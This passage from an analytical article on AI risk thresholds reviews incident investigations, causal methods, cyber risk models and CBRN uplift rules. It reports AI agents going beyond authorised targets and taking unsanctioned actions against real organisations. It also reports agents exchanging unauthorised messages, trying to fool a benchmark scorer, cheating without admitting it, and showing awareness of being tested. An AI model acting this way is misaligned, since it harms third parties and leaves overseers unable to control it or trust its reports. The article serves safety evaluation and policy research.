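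The research model's training gives other reasons to suspect it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and later found that it had learned some of the behaviour during training. Agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and over part of one training run they increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. This evidence helps explain how the behaviour may have arisen, but doesn't show how much less of it another model would have produced.

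After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of its safeguards. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, using the scaffold and system prompt (standing instructions) from its products could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The scaffold and prompt changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. METR did not assess whether the misuse classifiers, a separate safeguard, would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of its steps. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A replay like this can't show what the agents would have tried next if something had stopped them.

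Nobody has isolated the effect of the number of agents. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but it had no runs with fewer agents for comparison. It also could not do such runs with the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

The 700 agents in the attack did not fail independently either. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then between 0.8 and 3.5 percent of the agents took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. One agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on what happens to other units. Interference rules out treating each run as a separate trial with a fixed probability of harm. A company that ran a tenth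 as many agents might see far less than a tenth of the damage, or none.

The two investigations also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing impossible tasks. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main aim of about 60, and solutions or attempts were the main aim of 30. These figures are rough, because METR used Sol to classify the agents and did not check the results in detail. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that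 are trying to learn about the scorer.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR generally advises investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the behaviour's origins in training. To compare models, investigators would also need to know how many agents of each kind had run without incident.

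### A test that counted its runs

AISI had that count for an incident involving its own agents later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

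Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), and the 44 runs with other models had none. If all the runs were independent and Mythos and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, a gap this large between them would occur about 2 percent of the time.

The 19 actions were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files online with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so they are weaker evidence against that model than nine separate failures would be.

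The task also varied. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts than Sol, the prompts could explain part of the gap. They can't explain every case, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

Nobody varied what the agents knew about their limits, either. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. According to AISI, however, the prompt did not forbid other uses of the internet or deceiving people. Rerunning the challenge with an explicit prohibition would show how much that omission contributed.

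### Sol at 3, 6 and 48 percent

A simulation without real targets can start every run from the same state, so nothing one agent leaves behind can help the next. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol.

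The two percentages would fit, for example, 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. Even with so few runs, the 23-point gap would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Attributing the gap to the models also requires that both had the same scaffold, instructions, token budget and safeguards. If they did, the simulation is good evidence that Astra is more prone than Sol to this behaviour in this setting.

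It would still be a mistake to expect supply-chain attacks in 29 percent of Astra's ordinary work, or even to expect Astra to be the worse of the two elsewhere. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company describes a test, designed after the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The results come out in the opposite order:

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
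|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI, simulation | An unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI, after the incident | Going beyond the authorised target | 48%, without production safeguards | Astra: 0% |

Sol's rate varies by a factor of 17 between tests, partly because each counted something different. The reversal between Sol and Astra could have occurred because OpenAI improved Astra's behaviour on impossible tasks in particular, or because Astra is better at completing an attack once it starts one. Safeguards may also have differed, since OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without the production ones but doesn't say the same of Astra in that sentence. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. A developer deciding on a release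 should therefore use the test closest to the planned use rather than average the three.

### Using a release as an experiment

Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 15 were randomised trials. Researchers can't randomly give criminals access to AI and measure the resulting harm, so studies of actual fraud or cyber attacks usually have to rely on quasi-experimental methods, which look for a comparison group in events the researchers did not control.

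A phased release is the simplest source of a comparison group. If some users get a model months before others, an analyst can compare the two groups during those months. The main assumption is that the order of access is unrelated to how the users' outcomes would have changed without the model. A lottery or an alphabetical rollout might satisfy this assumption. Astra's release would not, because OpenAI gave it first to selected organisations, which probably differ from everyone else in their defences and their attractiveness to attackers.

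Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels. Suppose a voice-cloning model comes out in region A a year before region B. These are invented monthly averages of fraud reports per million people:

| | Year before release in A | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Region B | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The estimated effect is 18 − 10 = 8 reports a month. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that reports in A would also have risen by 10 without the model. But B's rise was 20 percent, and if A had also risen by 20 percent without the model, the increase would have been 8 reports and the estimated effect would be 10. The trends can't be parallel in both numbers and percentages when the regions start at different levels, so the analyst has to choose a scale. Data from earlier years can help show which scale fits better, though they can't prove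 that the pattern would have continued.

Fraud and cyber attacks also cross borders. If criminals in region A use the model to call people in region B, reports rise in both places and the estimate is too small. For cyber attacks, there may be no unaffected region.

An interrupted time series needs no second region. The analyst fits the trend before the release and looks for a break:

y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>D<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)D<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

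Here y<sub>t</sub> is the number of reports in month t, t<sub>0</sub> is the month of release, D<sub>t</sub> is 0 before release and 1 from then on, and e<sub>t</sub> is random error. β<sub>2</sub> measures a sudden jump and β<sub>3</sub> a change in slope. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. If reports in region A had been rising steadily by 1.5 a month throughout the two years, the yearly averages would differ by 18 and the method would estimate no effect, whereas difference-in-differences estimated 8.

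Frequent releases make the second half of that assumption hard to defend. A competitor may publish a similar model in the same month, and criminals may take months to adopt either one. A gradual change in slope could then result from any of several models. The method is more convincing for a sudden event that affects one system, such as a developer cutting off access to a tool that criminals already use.

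### Changes in reporting and defences

With all three methods, a change in reporting can look like a change in harm. If the true number of incidents stays the same but the share that people report rises from 10 to 30 percent, the number of recorded incidents triples.

OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May 2026. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack only on 21 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI has since searched millions of past runs with better detection methods, and AISI is auditing its earlier evaluations. More searching turns up more incidents, including old ones, so a plot of incidents by date of disclosure would probably exaggerate how suddenly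 the problem appeared in the summer of 2026.

Investigators can't rely on the models to supply missing information. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it tested had tried to cheat and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Improving defences can hide a growing capability. Suppose a new model doubles the number of attempted attacks from 100 to 200, while better monitoring cuts their success rate from 10 to 4 percent. Successful attacks fall from 10 to 8. The relevant number for a harm threshold is 8, but the fall doesn't mean the new model is less capable. Defences also affected the outcome of AISI's live-internet test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

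Whether to adjust for better defences depends on why they improved. If defenders used the new model to find and fix flaws, the improvement is an effect of the release, so an estimate of the release's total effect on harm should include it.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can adjust only for what someone has measured. The E-value, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

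E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose that fraud is twice as common among customers of banks in areas where a model is available, a risk ratio of 2. A hidden factor, such as heavier use of instant payments, could account for the whole difference only if it were strongly associated with both availability and fraud, after the analyst's existing adjustments. If the two associations were equally strong, each would need a risk ratio of at least 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

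The E-value formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can create. If the confounder's risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome are a and b, it can multiply the observed risk ratio, RR, by at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a = b = E and the limit equal to RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and the larger solution is the E-value. With RR = 2 and a = 2.5, b would have to be at least 6 for the confounder to explain the whole association.

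Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from 1.2 to 3.3, the E-value for its lower end is only about 1.7, so a fairly weak confounder could make the data compatible with no effect.

The risk ratio of 47 for the ExploitGym tasks has an E-value of about 93. It is hard to think of a hidden difference between solved and unsolved tasks that strong, so confounding alone is unlikely to explain the link between unsolved tasks and the message board. Few studies of fraud or cyber attacks will find risk ratios nearly as large.

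A high E-value does not rule out biased reporting. If people are twice as likely to report a fraud when they suspect AI, the reports can show a risk ratio of 2 even without a confounder or any extra fraud.

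## Risk models and expert estimates

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to estimate the harm it could cause, but incident records cover only past harm. Researchers have begun to build risk models to make these estimates. They divide the path from an AI system's capabilities to the damage into separate terms, assign a number to each and combine the numbers.

### Harm as a product

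For deliberate attacks, a common equation is

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success

If an attack has several steps that must all work, P(success) is itself a product with one probability for each step. AI can raise any term. It might attract new attackers, let each one attack more often, help more attacks succeed or bring richer victims within reach. An uplift trial can help estimate P(success), and incident records can help estimate the number of attempts.

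Suppose 20 criminals make 10 attempts each a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million. A new model might raise the success rate to 3 percent, the number of attempts by half, or both:

| | 2% success | 3% success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts | $20 million | $30 million |
| 300 attempts | $30 million | $45 million |

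Each change multiplies harm by 1.5 whichever comes first, so the dollars it adds depend on whether the other has already happened. On a logarithmic scale, the changes don't interact, and each accounts for half of the increase. Even so, if the harm threshold is $40 million, neither change has a fixed share of the crossing, because only the two together cross it.

An expected value can also hide the kind of harm a threshold covers. Four attacks a year that cause $5 million in damage each and a 2 percent yearly chance of one $1 billion attack both give an expected loss of $20 million a year, but only the second could breach a limit on the damage from a single incident.

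### Nine models of cyber attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the equation to nine combinations of attacker, target and method, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They split each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. They kept a step only if failing at it could ruin the attack.

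They first used threat reports, case studies and experts' advice to estimate every term, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. Experts then estimated how each term would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. No data connect scores on these benchmarks to success in real attacks, so the experts had to rely on judgement.

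Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks for each of ten terms. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed and revised their answers, a procedure known as a Delphi study. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

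To estimate the uncertainty in the total, the researchers turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each term and multiplies them. Each round takes all its values from the same expert, which matters when experts are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose one expert expects AI to change nothing and another expects it to triple both attempts and success rates. On average they expect harm to rise fivefold, (1 + 9)/2, but multiplying their average answers gives 2 × 2 = 4.

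AI from late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues divided the changes among the four terms using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, where the order in which the terms are changed does not affect the result. No term dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Expected harm from phishing rose most in proportion to its starting level, but a harm threshold in dollars depends on the absolute increase. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

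In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably came from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage could range from $1 million to $25 million and is most likely $5 million, the mean is $7.7 million. If the range narrows to between $3 million and $7 million, the mean falls to $5 million, although the most likely value is the same. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered expected harm in this way.

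### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware attacks on small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three terms were each 70 percent lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. In some comparisons, the human estimate of the total increase in harm was more than ten times the simulated one.

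The human experts weren't necessarily right. A few very high estimates pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution, so a threshold for expected harm would depend on those few much more than a threshold for median harm would. One expert put a term at a third of its level without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all the benchmark tasks behind one term, regardless of difficulty. But the gap between the human and simulated estimates is still a serious problem for the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates of uplift to check the simulated ones against.

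Using simulated experts was also circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its own Cybench score defined the state of the art it was assessing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that more capable models may give increasingly biased or strategic answers about AI risk.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, is also nearly saturated, so it can't show how much further a newer model would raise the risk. Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of it, and by July 2026 the best score was about 93 percent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

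### Which uncertain term moves the threshold

Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see how much the result changes. With 200 attempts a year and $5 million per success, harm reaches $40 million at a success rate of

p∗ = 40 / (200 × 5) = 4 percent

Suppose the number of attempts and the damage are both uncertain:

| Uncertain term | Range | Harm at 2% success | Success rate at which harm reaches $40 million |
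|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 to 400 | $10 million to $40 million | 8% to 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 million to $25 million | $4 million to $100 million | 20% to 0.8% |

When harm is a product of several terms, doubling any term doubles the harm, so the term with the widest proportional range, here the damage, moves the threshold most. In the earlier logistic example, where each point of capability added 0.1 to the log-odds of success, uncertainty about damage would spread the capability threshold over about 34 points, and uncertainty about attempts would spread it over about 14. A developer with these numbers would learn more about where to put the threshold by studying how much damage attacks cause than by running another hacking test.

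Varying one term at a time doesn't show the combined effect of errors in several terms. Murray and colleagues used a broader measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of harm with the distribution that would remain if one term were known. All four terms contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even if one of them were known exactly.

Sensitivity analysis can also show which conclusions hold even if the inputs are wrong. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage, mostly from phishing and other low-skill crime, and compared this with a reference level of $1 billion. Their figures scale with the cost of cybercrime without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of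 that interval, the added harm would still be almost $14 billion. Even if AI-assisted defence cancelled all the added low-skill crime, $18 billion of the original estimate would remain. Their conclusion about limiting access to vetted users is much less robust, because it depends on where in the interval the true cost lies.

The conclusion about public access is still only as reliable as the other inputs, and Anterola and colleagues chose the values for AI's effect themselves. They also took the $1 billion figure from a Californian law about single incidents, while their estimate is a yearly total of many small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a reference for scale. Varying the inputs can't reveal this kind of problem, because it lies in what the model calculates.

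### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each is the probability of success given success at all earlier steps. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, and the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. Averaged over all attackers, the success rate at each step is 50 percent, and multiplying five of these gives 3 percent. The true rate is about 30 percent, because more than half of the skilled attackers complete all five steps. Attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled, so their success rate at the second is 82 percent.

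Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, so the help it gives at different steps of an attack rises together. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their terms as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of success if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. But they say the order of multiplication need not match the order of the attack, in which case success at one step may not imply success at the rest. If attackers in the five-step example could try every step regardless of earlier failures, conditioning only on the previous step would give an overall chance of 23 percent instead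 of 30. This error is much smaller than the error from ignoring dependence, provided the experts picture the attackers who got that far.

Ignoring dependence between alternative routes causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If the same attackers can pass a step by either of two methods, each with a 50 percent success rate, treating the methods as independent gives a combined rate of 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent. The true rate is 59 percent, because unskilled attackers tend to fail at both. Leaving out a route makes the estimate too low. Anterola and colleagues consider this a danger in biology, where an attacker might synthesise a pathogen or take it from a culture collection.

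The main terms can also depend on each other. If the 100 extra attempts in the first example came from novices with a 1 percent success rate, there would be 6 + 1 = 7 successes a year and $35 million in harm. That total is below the $40 million threshold, whereas multiplying the terms as if they were independent gives a total above it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes representing such links with Bayesian networks, diagrams that give each term a probability for every combination of its influences. A yes-or-no term with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. With so few experts and so little data, most of these would be guesses.

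Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep risk models small and to build several on different assumptions. The same safeguard may come out as most helpful in all of the models even if their dollar totals differ widely. That is enough to choose between safeguards, but a harm threshold depends on the total.

### Limits on risk or on capability

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds even when the totals are this uncertain. A risk threshold addresses the concern directly instead of through a proxy such as capability. It can use the same unit for cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a developer can direct its safety work to where the danger is greatest. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper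 safeguards.

Their main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, as Jackson and colleagues note, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Estimates that differ tenfold between two groups of experts are far from meeting that standard.

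The direction of the error is also unclear. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, since they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. That would make them poor evidence that a system is below a limit. But the nine cyber models assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders don't respond, which pushes their estimates up.

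Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Small adjustments are enough because they compound. Lowering the probability of each of five steps from 50 to 40 percent cuts the chance of a successful attack by two-thirds, from 3.1 to 1.0 percent, and each change would be hard to dispute. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step. Separate assessors would find it harder to deliberately lower the overall estimate, but each would need to know which earlier steps to assume had succeeded. Otherwise, the calculation would ignore how the steps depend on each other.

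Even perfect estimates would not determine how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

They propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates would be one consideration among several until they become more reliable. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favors capability thresholds, and recommends that developers agree on them while designing an evaluation instead of debating them after seeing the results.

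This doesn't remove the uncertainty about harm. In the example, a developer unsure about the damage per attack could set the capability threshold at a success rate anywhere from 0.8 to 20 percent. But the developer makes that judgement before a particular release depends on it, when it has less to gain from a convenient answer.

Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach to cyber attacks. They propose that extra safeguards apply once a model can complete AISI's 32-step network attack, and they use the harm estimate to explain why that ability matters. They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to derive a threshold.

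## Rules for deciding that a threshold has been crossed

A developer that has chosen a threshold still needs a rule for deciding, from imperfect evidence, whether a model has crossed it. The developer can follow a demanding rule and act only once it has good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or follow a precautionary rule and act unless it has good evidence that the model has not. Amazon has published a detailed version of the demanding rule for weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI has used the precautionary rule for cyber attacks.

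### Amazon's rule for material uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model improved plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks written by people with little relevant training. Participants only wrote plans, so the study did not test the practical skill that held novices back in the wet-lab trial.

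For the first three weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course or something similar, but could not have finished a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons, they needed no training and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues reason that people with less training couldn't act on a model's advice, and that people with more could plan an attack without it. They add that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. That seems mistaken, because comparable groups would contain similar numbers of experts, who need no help and so would shrink the difference between the groups. Because of these limits, the result also doesn't apply to trained people, whom a model might help in other ways.

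The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. For each weapon type they formed three groups of 35 to 49 people:

- The control-only group wrote a plan in a six-hour session, using the internet through a traditional search engine.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan with the model's help on the first day.
- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model, then returned for a four-hour session to revise it with the model.

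Gupta and colleagues also tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models, which the wet-lab trial did not do.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security operations graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If their scores were far apart, another expert also graded the plan. Staff had removed remarks such as "the LLM told me", but the model's style might still have revealed its use in some plans. Asking graders to guess which plans were written with the model's help would be a simple way to check whether the blinding worked.

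The graders scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. They also estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause mass casualties. The rule for material uplift then applies two tests to each score:

- Statistical significance. The difference must be significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 20 comparisons would produce one false positive on average even if the model had no effect.
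- Practical significance. The average must rise by at least a tenth of the scale, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

A score has to pass both tests on plans written from scratch and also on revised plans. One such score is enough to find material uplift.

The two tests guard against different mistakes. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A 1-point gain would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level with 5,000 people in each group, though it would hardly matter. A 20-point gain could easily be luck if each group had only five people.

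However, a minimum gain of a tenth of the scale is a poor fit for rare events. If a model raised the probability of a successful attack from 1 to 6 percent, expected harm would rise sixfold, but the gain would cover only a twentieth of the scale. In the study, technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans written without the model had no chance at all, the gain on this score would have been only 7 points, too small to count as material. The other scores could still have met the minimum.

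### Two comparisons and a missing group

The study estimates how much the model helps with revision by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. But people in this group also had four more hours and a chance to reread their work after a break, and they might have improved their plans with a search engine alone. No group revised without the model, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of a second day.

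A fourth group that revised with only the search engine would solve the problem. If the crossover group gained 12 points and this group gained 8, the model's contribution would be 4 points, but the existing rule would record 12, above the 10-point minimum. Tiredness or boredom could also make second-day plans worse, and the existing rule would then understate the model's help.

The comparison for plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem, because both sides worked for one day. Requiring both comparisons to pass limits the error from the missing group, since a second day's work alone can't produce a finding of material uplift. It also makes false alarms rarer. If the model had no effect and each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two independent comparisons would both give false alarms only 0.25 percent of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher because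 both comparisons use the crossover group's first-day plans, and if those plans happened to score low, both gains would be exaggerated.

Requiring both comparisons to show the effect makes the rule miss more real crossings. If each comparison has a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both detect it only 36 percent of the time. Larger groups don't help much near the threshold. A model with a true gain of exactly 10 points will have an estimated gain below 10 about half the time, however many people take part, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 10 in both comparisons. The rule partly makes up for this by giving each model many scores it can pass on.

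It also misses a model that helps with only one of the two tasks. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found that the comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. A real attacker can choose whichever way of working is better, so a model that helps people start from scratch could raise the risk even if it makes existing plans worse.

### Several verdicts from the same plans

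Only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. For that domain, Gupta and colleagues mention significant technical gains only for plans written from scratch. Technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 28 percent for those plans and 17 percent for the revised ones. The revised plans' score would have met the rule only if the crossover group's first-day average had been 7 percent or lower.

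The study also applied three other criteria, without a comparison group, to the plans written or revised with the model. The thresholds are in brackets:

| | Material uplift | Rated expert-level (10%) | Contained technical instruction (70%) | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96.0% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
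| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96.0% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97.0% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

A developer that acted on expert-level ratings would act in all four domains, while one that acted on material uplift would act in one. The ratings describe the quality of the instruction in model-assisted plans, whereas uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Chemical plans had the highest share of expert-level ratings but showed no technical uplift, which could happen if a search engine was nearly as useful for that task.

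The criterion for technical instruction hardly separates the domains, because nearly any technical conversation would meet it. A conversation meets it if one of the model's replies contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram".

The last two columns form the reliability criterion, whose thresholds come from historical records. Of 387 chemical plots in one database, 214 led to the use of an agent and 11 caused at least 100 casualties, so the thresholds are 55 percent for use and 3 percent for casualties. But the graders' estimates aren't comparable with these records. Historically, about one chemical release in 19 caused at least 100 casualties, while the graders' averages, 11 percent for both measures, imply that almost every release would. The chemical plans may therefore have passed one threshold and failed the other because of how the graders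 estimated probabilities. The nuclear plans' 8 percent would even have passed the radiological delivery threshold of 7 percent.

Under Amazon's framework, a model counts as providing uplift in a domain only if it meets all the criteria, which happened only in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues still recommended further investigation in all four domains, with the highest priority for the radiological one. Before release, Amazon added training against the uses it was worried about and updated its content filter. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

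That retest is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but part of the fall could be regression to the mean. The highest of the four domain results was probably high partly by chance, so that domain's next result would tend to be lower even if the model hadn't changed. Retesting the original model alongside the modified one would show how much of the fall came from the safeguards.

### When nobody can rule out a crossing

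OpenAI took the precautionary approach in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, which could delay the release.

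OpenAI designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, its first model at that level. Two days after that, it released the model with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. According to its August notice, the company had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High level for biology. Later tests supported the precaution with Astra, but one case can't show how often such precautions prove unnecessary.

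A confidence interval illustrates the difference from Amazon's rule. Suppose a developer must act if AI at least doubles novices' success. In the wet-lab trial, the estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, a developer that requires evidence of a crossing (the whole interval above 2) would not act, while one that requires evidence of safety (the whole interval below 2) would.

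Small trials prove little either way, so a developer that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to run small trials under the first rule and large ones under the second.

Many trials have been very small. Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 biology trials, which had 8 to 10 people per condition and gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported these ratios without a significance test. A trial with groups that small would rarely prove a doubling, but a ratio of 2.53 would also make a doubling very hard to rule out.

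A precautionary rule needs a stated level of confidence. No finite test reduces the probability of a crossing to zero, so if "cannot rule out" covers any possibility at all, every model meets that condition. The developer also has to allow for weak elicitation, which a confidence interval doesn't account for.

Developers can take some precautionary measures without applying all of them at once. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. This suggests a rule with several levels of proof, in which weak evidence is enough for a temporary security measure but a long halt to development requires stronger evidence.

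### Allowances for what rivals have released

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its requirements because of what competitors have done. OpenAI said in its April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

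Google DeepMind's framework has a similar allowance. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 formally lets the company justify a release by citing small increases in risk relative to competitors. The paper lowered the framework's score for defining acceptable risk as a result.

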